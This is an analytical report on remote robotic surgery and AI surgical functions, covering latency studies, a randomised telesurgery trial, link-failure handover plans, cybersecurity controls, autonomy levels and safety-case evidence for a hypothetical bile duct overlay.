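Published limits on delay range from 100 to about 700 milliseconds, partly because the tasks differ. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* gives one explanation: with a small delay, people reach a target about as quickly as usual, but with a longer one they repeatedly overshoot it. If the target is still, they can avoid this by moving a little and waiting for the picture to update, but living tissue moves while they wait.

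Nankaku and colleagues therefore tested delay on a moving target. They mounted four tasks, such as passing rings from one hand to the other, on a platform that moved 12 times a minute, roughly the rate of breathing. Most of the 34 participants were medical students and young doctors, and five were senior surgeons with robotic experience. The delay was 0, 70, 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, which included delay from the network and the video equipment but not from the robot's mechanics.

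A delay of 70 milliseconds made the tasks take 13% to 24% longer. There was no significant difference between 70 and 100 milliseconds, but there was a clear one between 100 and 150. Dropped rings and similar mistakes became much more common only between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The researchers concluded that delays of up to 100 milliseconds may be acceptable.

The evidence for that exact figure is weak. All four tasks took 3% to 9% longer at 100 milliseconds than at 70, so the lack of a significant difference may only reflect the small number of participants. Everyone also did the tasks in order of increasing delay, so practice may have hidden some of the effect, or tiredness may have exaggerated it. The researchers also based the limit on the finding that senior surgeons at 100 milliseconds performed about as well as people without delay who had never led an operation. A patient would want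 to know whether the same surgeon does worse at a distance, and performance was already worse at 70 milliseconds. The simulated delay never varied and no data was lost, so a real network could be harder to work with.

Surgeons may not notice the effect of delay. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* reports that they hardly notice delays of up to 200 milliseconds, almost three times the delay that slowed Nankaku's participants. A surgeon's opinion that the link is perfect is therefore weak evidence that it is. In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) ask whether clinical claims about delay are too optimistic.

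Software can hide some of the delay by predicting what the remote robot is doing. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* describes a bench test in which a predictive model shortened a peg-moving task by 4% at a delay of 300 milliseconds and by 14% at 900. The task still took longer at 900 milliseconds with the model (242 seconds) than at 600 without it (202 seconds). Prediction also adds a hazard, because the predicted picture can show an instrument clear of tissue that has since moved.

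### From New York to Strasbourg

In September 2001 Jacques Marescaux, in New York, used the ZEUS robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. *From the operating room to the cloud* gives the distance as about 6,200 km and the round-trip delay over a dedicated fibre network as about 155 milliseconds. The operation took 54 minutes and had no complications, according to *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery*. From this patient and six pigs, Marescaux's team estimated that a delay of up to 330 milliseconds would be acceptable.

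A single successful operation shows only that remote surgery is possible. A Canadian group led by Mehran Anvari came closer to a regular service by performing 21 operations from Hamilton, Ontario, on patients about 400 km away in North Bay. No patient had a serious complication during surgery, and no operation was converted to open surgery. The delay was 135 to 140 milliseconds, but the signal's travel through the fibre can account for only about 4 milliseconds of that. Better equipment was therefore likely to reduce the delay more than a shorter route would.

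Telesurgery then progressed slowly for about 20 years. The 2001 link was costly, and robots and networks were not yet good enough. The revival came largely from China, with newer robots and faster networks.

### The first randomised trial

Wang, Xia and colleagues report the first randomised trial of telesurgery in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (BMJ, January 2026). They screened 381 patients at five Chinese hospitals between December 2023 and June 2024 and enrolled 72, of whom 40 needed their prostate removed and 32 needed part of a kidney removed. A computer assigned half of each group to telesurgery and half to surgery using the same robot with the surgeon in the room. For telesurgery, surgeons in Beijing operated on patients in the other four cities, and surgeons in those cities operated on patients in Beijing.

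The robot was the four-armed MP1000 from Edge Medical, a Shenzhen company whose staff were among the researchers. Two dedicated lines from different telephone companies carried the commands and the picture. Each could carry 60 megabits a second, about a hundredth of what the gallbladder robot's uncompressed picture would need. The two teams spoke over a separate 5G wireless link, so they could still have talked if the robot's connection had failed. A back-up console was in the patient's operating room.

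| Route from Beijing | Distance (km) | Minimum for fibre (ms) | Average round trip (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urumqi | 2,800 | 28 | 47.5 | 0.08 |
| Hangzhou | 1,250 to 1,300 | 13 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
| Harbin | 1,250 to 1,300 | 13 | 22.8 | 0.05 |
| Hefei | 1,000 | 10 | 20.1 | 0.06 |

(The paper swaps the distances to Hangzhou and Harbin between its methods and its results.)

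The standard deviation measures how much the delay varied. The delay was almost constant on three routes, but the delay to Hangzhou varied about 100 times as much as the delay to Harbin. The average number of lost frames per operation was between 0 and 1.5, depending on the route. These round-trip times include only the network delay. Adding 50 milliseconds for compression, as in Nankaku's laboratory, would bring the Urumqi route to about 100 milliseconds, the limit that Nankaku and colleagues suggested.

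An operation counted as a success if it followed the planned steps, caused no obvious injury to a large blood vessel or neighbouring organ, needed no change of method and was not postponed because of a malfunction. Switching from the remote console to the local one counted as a failure. The surgical team judged each case against these criteria, knowing which kind of operation it was.

The trial tested non-inferiority, meaning whether telesurgery was worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 10 percentage points. No earlier trial could guide the choice of margin, so the researchers and an engineer settled it by discussion, taking into account reported success rates of 79% to 97% for the da Vinci. They expected at least 98% of operations to succeed in both groups. If the comparison group had a 98% success rate, telesurgery could have succeeded in as few as 88% of operations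 and stayed within the margin.

Nine patients withdrew, four from the telesurgery group and five from the local surgery group. Wang and colleagues attributed the withdrawals to a lack of confidence in Chinese-made robots and in telesurgery, and most of the nine chose surgery with a da Vinci robot instead. That left 32 patients who had telesurgery and 31 who had local surgery.

All 32 remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The one failure happened before anaesthesia, when a piece of equipment crushed a cable, and the patient had the operation three days later. The headline result of 36 successes out of 36 for telesurgery includes the four patients who withdrew, whose outcomes the researchers filled in with a statistical model. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points in favour of telesurgery, with a plausible range from 3 points worse to 15 points better, which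 is within the margin.

The groups also had similar blood loss and hospital stays. The one serious complication was a heart attack in the telesurgery group. Surgeons rated the remote operations as much less work, 29 against 48 on a scale of 0 to 100, and pathologists found cancer at the edge of the removed tissue in 3% of telesurgery patients and 16% of the others. There is no good reason to expect distance to make an operation easier. Wang and colleagues suspect that the workload scores are biased because the surgeons knew which kind of operation they were doing. They call for more research on the difference in cancer at the tissue edge, which could be due to chance.

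### What 32 operations cannot show

By the rule of three, 32 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%, which is just inside the margin. If the link failed in one operation out of 50, there would be a 52% chance of no link failures in a trial of this size. A serious injury that occurred once in 1,000 operations, the limit in the gallbladder robot's top claim, would almost certainly not occur during the trial.

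The conditions were also close to ideal. Every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations, engineers inspected the lines before each case, and the trial excluded patients with a body mass index above 30 or severe heart disease. Using expert surgeons was fair in one respect, because telesurgery is meant to bring experts to distant patients. But experts are better at compensating for a poor picture or a sticking instrument, so their results don't show how an average surgeon would perform on the same link. The trial included no gallbladder operations, so it provides no evidence about bile duct injuries.

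Naeem Soomro of the Royal College of Surgeons of England told reporters that the risks to patients were not yet fully understood, according to Medical Brief's *Telesurgery successful from 2 000km away* (2026). Soomro thinks the findings do not yet show that telesurgery is as safe and effective as ordinary robotic surgery in routine practice.

### Other operations on patients

The study closest to the gallbladder robot compared 20 gallbladder removals over a 5G link with 20 local ones. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews it alongside other recent series and reports that the two groups had similar results. One of the other series covered 11 urological operations between continents, with delays of 46 to 167 milliseconds, and another covered ten stomach bypasses. Neither reported complications. Even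 if none of the 20 remote gallbladder removals caused a major bile duct injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 15% by the rule of three, compared with 0.2% for laparoscopic operations in the Medicare records.

Artifon and colleagues also describe five operations they performed in São Paulo in February and March 2026 with the Toumai robot from the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot. The console and the patient were in hospitals 5 km apart, connected by the public health system's existing wired network. The console showed a delay of about 12 milliseconds, but the team noted only one reading per operation and kept no continuous record of variation in the delay or of lost data.

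Two of the five operations had a technical problem, and the long-distance network caused neither. Near the end of a prostate removal, a cable came loose beside the patient and cut the console off from the robot. The bedside surgeon took over and finished the last ten minutes or so without further trouble. During a hysterectomy, the power failed at the patient's hospital, and a back-up supply kept the robot running. The cable crushed in the Chinese trial was also near the robot, and a test of the long-distance link could miss faults in such cables.

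The first US investigational trial began on 14 June 2025, when Vipul Patel, a surgeon at the Florida hospital group AdventHealth, removed the prostate of a 67-year-old man in Angola. According to the American College of Surgeons, the signal travelled through 10,000 miles of fibre by way of Brazil, and Patel noticed no delay. At 1 millisecond per 100 km, the fibre alone must have added about 160 milliseconds of delay, which is more than Nankaku's limit.

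After ten operations on this route, the study moved inside the United States. On 25 October 2026 Patel, in Celebration, Florida, operated on a 66-year-old man with prostate cancer 35 miles away in Minneola, while another surgeon, Marcio Moschovas, stayed with the patient. AdventHealth found no earlier published account of robotic telesurgery between two US sites, according to WDBO's *An AdventHealth surgeon successfully performed remote telesurgery on a patient* (2026). Patel used the Toumai, according to EconoTimes' *Florida Surgeon Performs Robotic Prostatectomy From 35 Miles Away* (2026). The researchers are recording how the robot's alarms and fallback procedures perform.

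The FDA permitted the study under an investigational device exemption, which lets researchers use an uncleared device on patients to collect data. The exemption does not mean that the FDA considers the system safe or effective. Still, the study's records of link failures and handovers would be useful to the gallbladder robot's maker, because the distance is close to that robot's 50 km.

### When the link fails

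The gallbladder robot's maker can reduce failures by adding a second line. Suppose each line drops out in one operation out of 1,000. If the dropouts were independent, both lines would fail in the same operation about once in a million operations. But if one dropout in 20 comes from something the lines share, such as a trench or a power supply, both would fail about once in 20,000 operations. A second line would not have helped with the loose cable in São Paulo.

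So the robot needs a plan for losing contact with the surgeon during an operation. The time limits in the plan below are invented.

| Stage | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | No valid command arrives for 50 ms, or the surgeon's picture is more than 200 ms old | The software ignores the console and switches off the electrosurgical current |
| Hold | Until the link is steady again | Brakes hold the arms, closed jaws stay closed, and the bedside screen keeps its picture |
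| Hand over | After 10 seconds, or sooner if anyone asks | The bedside surgeon takes control |
| Convert | The robot itself has failed, or the bedside surgeon cannot continue safely with it | The team removes the instruments and continues by laparoscopy or open surgery |

The stop has to cover both directions of the link. Without new commands the arms stay where they are, but if only the picture fails, they keep following the commands of a surgeon who cannot see. The patient cart can detect this if every command from the console includes the number of the last frame the headset displayed. The cart can then calculate the age of the surgeon's picture, which is normally about 125 milliseconds, including the time the command takes to reach the cart. If the picture freezes, its age reaches the 200-millisecond limit 75 milliseconds later. In that time a tip at top speed travels 1.5 mm, which leaves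 room to brake within 2 mm.

Artifon and colleagues set no such numerical limits. The remote surgeon decided when the delay or the picture had become unacceptable, much as surgeons decide when to convert an ordinary robotic operation. Relying on judgement avoids needless stops, but it depends on the surgeon noticing the problem. Combining an automatic limit for the stop with human judgement about the handover limits both needless stops and unnoticed problems.

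Restoring a lost link also creates hazards. The surgeon's hand may have moved while the link was down, so the software must start again from the hand's new position, as it does after the surgeon uses the clutch pedal. The bedside surgeon may also have taken over, and if the software then returned control to the remote console by itself, two surgeons would be commanding the same arms. On the gallbladder robot, only one console may have control at a time, and the remote surgeon regains it only when the bedside surgeon hands it back.

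How a surgeon takes over also depends on the robot. In the Chinese trial, a local surgeon would have moved to the back-up console. On the gallbladder robot, the second surgeon is scrubbed, and sitting down at a console would leave the patient without a surgeon at the bedside. The maker could require a third qualified person, or expect the second surgeon to continue with hand-held laparoscopic instruments.

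The table of branches allows one minute for the takeover. The maker could test this by cutting the link without warning during simulated operations, including at bad moments such as halfway through closing a clip. If the maker tested 60 teams and all of them took over within a minute, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one takeover in 20 would take longer. If the link failed in one operation out of 100, slow takeovers would affect fewer than one operation in 2,000.

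All of this depends on a capable surgeon at the bedside, but telesurgery is meant for places that lack one. Artifon and colleagues accepted patients only if a surgeon who could finish the operation alone was present. This requirement weakens the case for remote gallbladder removal in particular. Many general surgeons can remove a gallbladder by laparoscopy, so it is easy to find someone who can take over, but the patient gains little from a distant expert. When the operation is to remove a cancerous prostate, a distant expert may help the patient a great deal, but a small hospital will struggle to find anyone who can take over.

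### Two teams under two sets of laws

The remote surgeon cannot look at the patient directly, and the bedside team cannot see the surgeon's hands. In São Paulo, the teams rehearsed changes of control before the first patient and announced them aloud. The safety case should name the person at each site who can order a stop and list a failed voice link as a reason to pause.

Telesurgery also changes the consent process. The São Paulo patients signed a separate form, which explained that the surgeon would be elsewhere and described the network failures that could lead to a handover. They could refuse telesurgery and still have conventional robotic or open surgery.

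In the United States, a doctor generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is, so a surgeon 50 km away across a state line may need a second licence. The patient's hospital also has to approve the surgeon, and after an injury lawyers may have to divide liability among the surgeon, two hospitals, the robot's maker and a telephone company. The Society for Robotic Surgery's *Regulatory Boundaries and Emerging Frameworks in Robotic, Incisionless, and Distributed Surgery* (2026), the agenda for a July meeting, lists licences, liability and hospital approval among the questions that may fall outside device regulation. It also lists delay, cybersecurity and safe handover as open questions. Remote teleoperation was one of the two subjects of the FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), a December workshop.

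The gallbladder robot's maker cannot settle these matters, but it can limit the claim to hospitals that have. The claim already requires a network that meets the maker's specification. It could also require a written agreement between the two hospitals on who maintains the link and who is responsible for each part of the operation.

### Intruders on the network

An intruder on the network could block the link, alter the commands or the picture, or take control of the robot. In risk management, this is another hazard, with injuries like those from an ordinary fault, but its probability is harder to estimate. The rule of three assumes that future operations will resemble past ones, and an intruder can change that at any time. The maker therefore learns almost nothing about the risk of an attack from 3,000 operations without one. An intruder can also cause two rare faults at once, so it is wrong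 to multiply their probabilities.

Makers therefore usually estimate how hard a weakness would be to exploit, instead of how often somebody will exploit it. For the gallbladder robot, the main controls might be these:

| Hazard | Control | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody alters or repeats commands or pictures | Every message has a code that proves its origin and a number that proves it is new, and the software discards the rest | An intruder who already controls the console can send valid messages |
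| Somebody blocks or slows the link | A private line, a second line and the stop-and-hand-over plan | The operation still stops |
| Somebody connects from a console without permission | The surgeon proves their identity, and the bedside team accepts each session in person | Staff may accept out of habit |
| Somebody exploits a flaw in old software | The maker tracks every component and issues updates | Hospitals may install them late |

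Encryption keeps the patient's data private, but it cannot keep the link open. If the link is lost, the patient depends on the bedside surgeon, as in any other network failure. The checks take far less than a millisecond on modern hardware, so they hardly add to the delay. The arm also needs its own protection against a bad command that looks valid. The speed limits provide some of this protection, and a model-based check like the one for RAVEN II would provide more.

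In the US, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, requires makers to deal with these hazards. It applies to any "cyber device", meaning a device with software that can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to a cyberattack. The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after release, including a way for outsiders to report them. It must design the device and related systems to give reasonable assurance that they are secure, and must provide updates, urgently if a weakness could cause uncontrolled risk. It must also list the software components, including commercial and open-source ones. For the gallbladder robot, that list would include the headset's operating system.

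Using a private network doesn't exempt the robot. In its June 2025 guidance, the FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly, including devices with an ordinary network socket or USB port, whether or not the maker intends anyone to connect them. The duty would therefore apply to the gallbladder robot even in a hospital that never used the remote option.

Section 524B covers applications to sell a device, not applications for an investigational exemption. This duty therefore does not apply to the robot in the Florida study for now, although the FDA recommends that researchers include security information when they apply for an exemption.

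## Adding AI functions

Engineers can specify what a motor controller or a network link should do and then test it against that specification. The gallbladder robot's overlay learned to recognise bile ducts from recordings of operations, without written rules for doing so, and the maker can only infer how it will perform on new patients from its results on others. How much evidence this requires depends largely on the safeguards between the software's output and the patient.

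### How the output reaches the patient

An AI function can inform the surgeon, limit the instruments or move them. The overlay only informs the surgeon, so a wrong mark can do harm only if someone believes it. The same software would limit the instruments if the maker also used the mark to stop them 3 mm short of the duct, and it would move them if it placed the clips on the gallbladder's own duct.

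| What the AI function does | How a mistake reaches the patient | What the surgeon can do |
|---|---|---|
| Informs the surgeon | The surgeon believes a wrong mark and cuts | Look for other evidence before cutting |
| Limits the instruments | The software leaves the real duct unprotected, or blocks a clip that would stop a bleed | Override the limit, if there is time |
| Moves the instruments | An instrument clips or cuts the wrong structure | Stop the instrument before it gets there |

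Some knee robots already stop the surgeon's saw at a boundary set in a plan the surgeon approved before the operation, and bone keeps its shape. A boundary around a bile duct would have to move with every breath, and it would be wrong whenever the software misidentified the duct. Surgeons who know that the instrument tips will stop short of the duct may also work faster near it, which leaves less room for error if the software protects the wrong structure.

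When the software moves the instruments, the surgeon may have no time to intervene. If an instrument tip starts moving the wrong way at 20 mm a second, it travels about 6 mm, the width of a normal main bile duct, before the surgeon can stop it. This is because the surgeon's picture is 70 milliseconds old, a fast human reaction takes 200 milliseconds and the arm needs about 30 milliseconds to stop. Heather Agler, a deputy director of the FDA's office for surgical devices, lists errors that take effect before anyone can interrupt them as a risk in her slides, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026).

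### Levels of autonomy

The division of work between a surgeon and a robot is usually described as a level of autonomy, on a scale from 0 (none) to 5. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that the scale is based on an IEC technical report, which splits a task into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. With the bile duct overlay, the software helps generate options and the surgeon does the rest.

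In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched FDA databases for surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023 and assigned each a level of autonomy. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand to find 49 robots.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves only as the surgeon directs | 42 | da Vinci |
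| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preset action within one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the patient and carries it out while the surgeon watches | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants |
| 4, high autonomy | Does whole operations with little human intervention | 0 | |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates with no human involved | 0 | |

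Only 19 of the 49 robots came with clinical data: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1. Two robots' FDA submissions included machine learning, which the robots used to align the patient with scans, move the camera and take 3D measurements. Three more robots had machine learning in their marketing but not in the FDA's summaries, so a hospital cannot assume that the FDA examined an AI feature mentioned in a brochure.

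The levels are not applied consistently. The 2024 review put robotic bone milling at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, puts it at level 4, although in both the surgeon approves the plan and supervises the cut. A maker will tell readers more by stating who generates, selects, executes and monitors than by quoting a level.

The autonomy level also doesn't measure risk, as Lee, Baker and colleagues acknowledge. One of the three robots they place at level 3 harvests hair for transplants. The gallbladder robot stays at level 1 with its overlay switched on, even though a wrong mark could lead to a severed bile duct.

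In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft white paper for a society of American surgeons, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues propose sorting devices by risk instead. They contrast diagnostic AI, where somebody may still catch a mistake, with a surgical system that wrongly guides a surgeon to cut the bile duct. But the overlay fits two of their tiers: the moderate tier, which includes real-time surgical guidance, and the high tier, which includes AI-guided navigation around critical anatomy and would require randomised trials.

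Since the review, the FDA's count of authorised robotic systems has passed 50, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, which covers a December 2026 agency meeting. Becker's Spine Review's *Monogram earns FDA nod for knee replacement robot* reports one of the additions.

Agler describes two AI functions that recognise surgical instruments in the camera image. Moon Surgical's Maestro moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument centred. A function in Medtronic's Touch Surgery marks where an instrument left the image, which addresses the hazard of a forceps pressing unseen on the liver. Maestro's camera control would probably count as level 2, since the 2024 review listed automated camera control among the features of a level 2 robot.

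A robot's appearance is a poor guide to its level of autonomy. In July 2026, researchers in San Diego reported that humanoid robots had removed a pig's gallbladder. Surgeons controlled the robots remotely, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026), so the robots belong at level 1 with the da Vinci.

### Guiding a biopsy and recognising anatomy

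Intuitive's Ion robot steers a thin tube through the airways so that a doctor can sample a small lump, or nodule, deep in the lung. The doctor follows a route planned on a CT scan, but the nodule may have shifted since the scan. In 2025 the FDA cleared AI software that compares live images with the original plan and adjusts the view along the route, MedTech Dive reported. Hospitals in 10 countries had more than 900 Ion systems by the end of June 2025. Intuitive began with a limited launch to learn how the software performed in different settings, and planned a wider US release for 2026. The report gives no test results, so it doesn't show how far off the corrected position typically is.

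The software only changes what the doctor sees, but an error could do harm that nobody in the room would notice. If an 8 mm nodule has moved 10 mm and the software fails to correct for it, a needle aimed at the centre of the planned spot passes 6 mm from the nodule's edge. The pathologist finds healthy tissue, and the patient may go home with an untreated cancer. A good test would therefore check the needle's position with separate imaging and follow patients whose biopsies found no cancer for long enough to detect any that were missed.

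The nearest precedent for drawing anatomy on surgical video is TESSA, a Smith+Nephew system for arthroscopy (keyhole surgery inside a joint). AI software turns an MRI or CT scan into a 3D model of the patient's joint, and TESSA lays the model over the live video. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) reports that the FDA authorised TESSA through De Novo, its route for new types of device, but gives no accuracy figures.

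The bile duct overlay has a harder task than the other systems. TESSA starts from a scan of the same patient and can line its model up with the bone in a joint. Instrument trackers such as Maestro's detect manufactured objects that are the same in every patient. The gallbladder robot's software has to find a soft duct, whose course varies from person to person, from the video alone, so clearance of the other systems is not evidence that it can.

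### Robots that do the surgery

SRT-H, from Johns Hopkins University, moves the instruments itself. One learned model monitors the operation and generates the next instruction in ordinary language, including corrections when a movement has gone wrong. Another turns the instruction into movements. The researchers trained the system on videos of surgeons removing gallbladders from pig cadavers, with captions for each of 17 steps (Periop Leader, 2025). They then tested it on eight sets of gallbladders and livers removed from pigs, GDN Online reported. SRT-H identified the ducts and arteries, placed the clips and made the cuts in all eight without human help, but took longer than a surgeon would.

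The researchers made the test harder by changing the robot's starting position and adding dyes that looked like blood, according to Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming*. This supports a claim that the robot can cope with some variety, but eight successes give little information about how often it would fail. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 31%. Counting the 8 × 17 = 136 steps without a failure gives an upper bound of about 2.2% per step, which looks stronger, but a robot that failed in 2.2% of steps would also fail in 31% of 17-step operations.

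The headline figure of 100% includes steps that the robot completed only after a miss. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins' AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* reports that the robot recovered on its own when it first missed an instrument placement. Recovery is useful, but a miss that is harmless on a dead organ could tear an artery in a patient. A test meant to support a safety case should count every attempt and record what the instrument touched on each miss.

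Critics pointed out at the time that dead organs don't breathe, move or bleed. Johns Hopkins had used an earlier robot, STAR, to operate on a live pig in 2022, but STAR needed marked tissue and a fixed plan. In September 2026 another group reported using a learned system in live animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a small recorder that fits on a surgeon's ordinary laparoscopic instruments. The researchers used its recordings to train a robot to remove an appendix with two instruments, without any examples collected on the robot itself.

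Training the system beforehand on organs outside the body did not change any decision the robot made in the live animals. This is one result for one operation, and it concerns training data, not test data. Still, it is a reason to doubt that good performance on dead tissue predicts much about performance on living tissue. A maker who wants to rely on results from dead organs would have to show that it does.

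Other work in 2026 gave the robot a smaller role. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) reports tests of several general-purpose learning methods on suture following, in which an assistant manages the thread while the surgeon sews. The researchers concluded that this kind of help is feasible. The robot and the surgeon pull on the same thread, so the risks depend on both of them, and testing the robot alone would miss some of those risks.

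*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, notes a lack of clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in humans. Bone-milling robots have operated on patients for years, but they follow a programmed path through rigid material.

### Reports of injuries with a sinus navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, after selling it for about three years, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning. The machine-learning software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, examines what followed.

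According to the article, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, or fewer than three a year, and has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, or about 25 a year. These unconfirmed reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of them, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked the fluid that surrounds the brain through the nose, one suffered a punctured skull base, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

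AI is only alleged to have caused any of this. Both stroke patients sued in Texas, and according to one suit, the product was arguably safer before the change. One of the patients also claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the claims, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said that the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries.

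The jump in reports can't settle the dispute, because nobody has published how many operations used TruDi. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would hardly have changed. Publicity can also prompt reports, and a software release may change more than the AI. But surgeons and hospitals leave many faults unreported, so the true number could be higher.

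The gallbladder robot's maker can avoid the same problem by recording, for each operation, the software version, whether the mark was on, and where the mark and the instruments were at each cut. Comparing injuries with the mark on and off would still need care, because surgeons may switch it on mainly for difficult patients.

Early recalls seem fairly common among AI devices. Tuoi Tre News reported that researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. A fault that appears that soon was probably present at release.

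### Why "the surgeon supervises" needs evidence

All the level 2 and level 3 robots in the 2024 review rely on the surgeon to control risk by reviewing what the robot proposes and deciding what it should do. A maker who writes "the surgeon supervises" in a safety case is claiming that the surgeon is paying attention, has evidence other than the AI's output, has time to act on it, and will still check the AI after hundreds of operations in which it was right. In one of the TruDi lawsuits, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed no awareness of being anywhere near the artery, which, if true, means the surgeon had nothing to check the system against.

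Take an invented case in which the overlay misses 5% of bile ducts, because it draws no mark or draws one in the wrong place. If surgeons notice 90% of the misses, the share that gets past both the software and the surgeon is

5% × 10% = 0.5%

If surgeons come to rely on the overlay and notice only half, the share is

5% × 50% = 2.5%

In 1,000 operations, that is 25 unnoticed misses instead of 5. Most would not cause injury, since the surgeon may not be about to cut near the duct. But the risk has risen fivefold with no change in the software, and the maker would have to reduce the overlay's miss rate from 5% to 1% to offset this.

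Improving the overlay may make surgeons less watchful, because they see fewer misses. If a new version misses 2% of ducts but surgeons now notice only 70% of those misses, 2% × 30% = 0.6% of ducts go unnoticed, slightly more than before the improvement.

Agler lists this tendency to defer to a system even when it is wrong, known as automation bias, and describes it as well documented across healthcare AI. Agler also lists the opposite problem, in which users distrust the system and ignore it. A surgeon who has seen too many misplaced marks may ignore the one that would have prevented an injury. A surgeon who interacts less with a device may also lose track of what it and the patient are doing, and so be poorly prepared to step in.

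None of this shows that surgeons would be better off without the overlay, since it could also stop some of them from cutting the wrong duct through their own mistake. To find out whether it helps, the maker needs to compare surgeons who have the overlay with surgeons who don't, because comparing the overlay with a panel of experts wouldn't answer that question.

### Building the argument for the bile duct overlay

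The safety case must show that surgeons who use the overlay injure the main bile duct no more often than surgeons who operate without it. The template that Bagheri and colleagues published for learning-enabled medical devices provides part of the structure. They ask whether the data are good enough, whether the model meets its requirements, and whether it is safe once it is part of the device. Their example, software that predicts blood glucose for an artificial pancreas, also shows how evidence on each point can mislead.

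The template calls for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the overlay, relevant recordings come from the same endoscope and operation. A complete set includes inflamed and scarred gallbladders, bleeding, smoke and less common duct layouts.

Accuracy is harder to judge, because experts may disagree about where a buried duct is. The maker can often settle the question by finding the point in the recording where the surgeon has exposed the duct and tracing its position back to the earlier pictures. This doesn't work in the most difficult operations, where the surgeon may give up before exposing the duct. The maker should count those operations separately instead of dropping them.

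Bagheri and colleagues trained their model on simulated patients. They discarded 10 of the 30 because the simulator had given them impossible negative blood glucose values, and the rest included no elderly people. Only about one sample in 900 showed dangerously low glucose, but they counted the requirement to include patients with frequent glucose problems as met because a few such samples were present. They acknowledged that the set was unbalanced and lacked data on exercise.

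The maker should test an AI function on recordings from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. A 50-minute gallbladder removal recorded at 60 frames a second yields 180,000 pictures, and neighbouring ones are nearly identical. If the maker shuffled the pictures and set aside a fifth for testing, the same patients would appear in both the training and test data. The maker should also use the test set only once, because if it tries 20 versions and keeps the best, that version's score will be partly luck.

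The choice of measure matters as much. An overlay that colours in 95% of the duct's pixels may be missing only the edges in every patient, which is harmless, or the whole duct in one patient out of 20. Daniel Hashimoto, a co-author of the draft by Guzman and colleagues, similarly warns in a margin comment that people can tailor such measures to suit the algorithm instead of the clinical aim. The overlay's maker should count the operations in which the mark was absent or more than 3 mm out of place when the surgeon was about to cut.

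A low average error can also hide predictions that contradict basic physiology. The glucose model's typical error was 3 mg/dL, against a limit of 12. Yet when the researchers used mathematical proof tools to test it against basic facts, such as that insulin lowers blood glucose, it violated every rule they tested. They then narrowed the conditions and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some of the rules held. Using a larger network fixed some violations but introduced a new one. Trial and error is reasonable in exploratory research, but a reviewer should not accept a requirement rewritten after the model failed it.

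**Performance by subgroup.** An invented breakdown shows where the overlay's 5% of misses might come from.

| State of the gallbladder | Share of operations | Ducts missed | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little inflammation | 70% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Inflamed | 25% | 8% | 2.0% |
| Badly scarred | 5% | 32% | 1.6% |

A hospital that takes mostly emergencies might see these patients in proportions of 30%, 45% and 25%, and the same software would then miss 12% of ducts. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) accounts for this by defining reliability in terms of the probability that the model misclassifies a random input, drawn in the proportions that occur in real use. Its case studies are mainly of underwater and ground vehicles, but the principle applies to surgery too, and the maker would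 have to state the mix of patients alongside the 5%.

Cases from rare groups need to be collected deliberately. A test set of 600 consecutive operations would include only about 30 badly scarred gallbladders. If the overlay missed the duct in 10 of them, the true rate could be from 17% to 53%. Estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 330 such operations, which would mean recording 6,700 consecutive patients or seeking out the difficult cases. Results should also be broken down by body weight, age, sex, earlier abdominal surgery and hospital, because a model that works well for most patients can still work badly for the rest.

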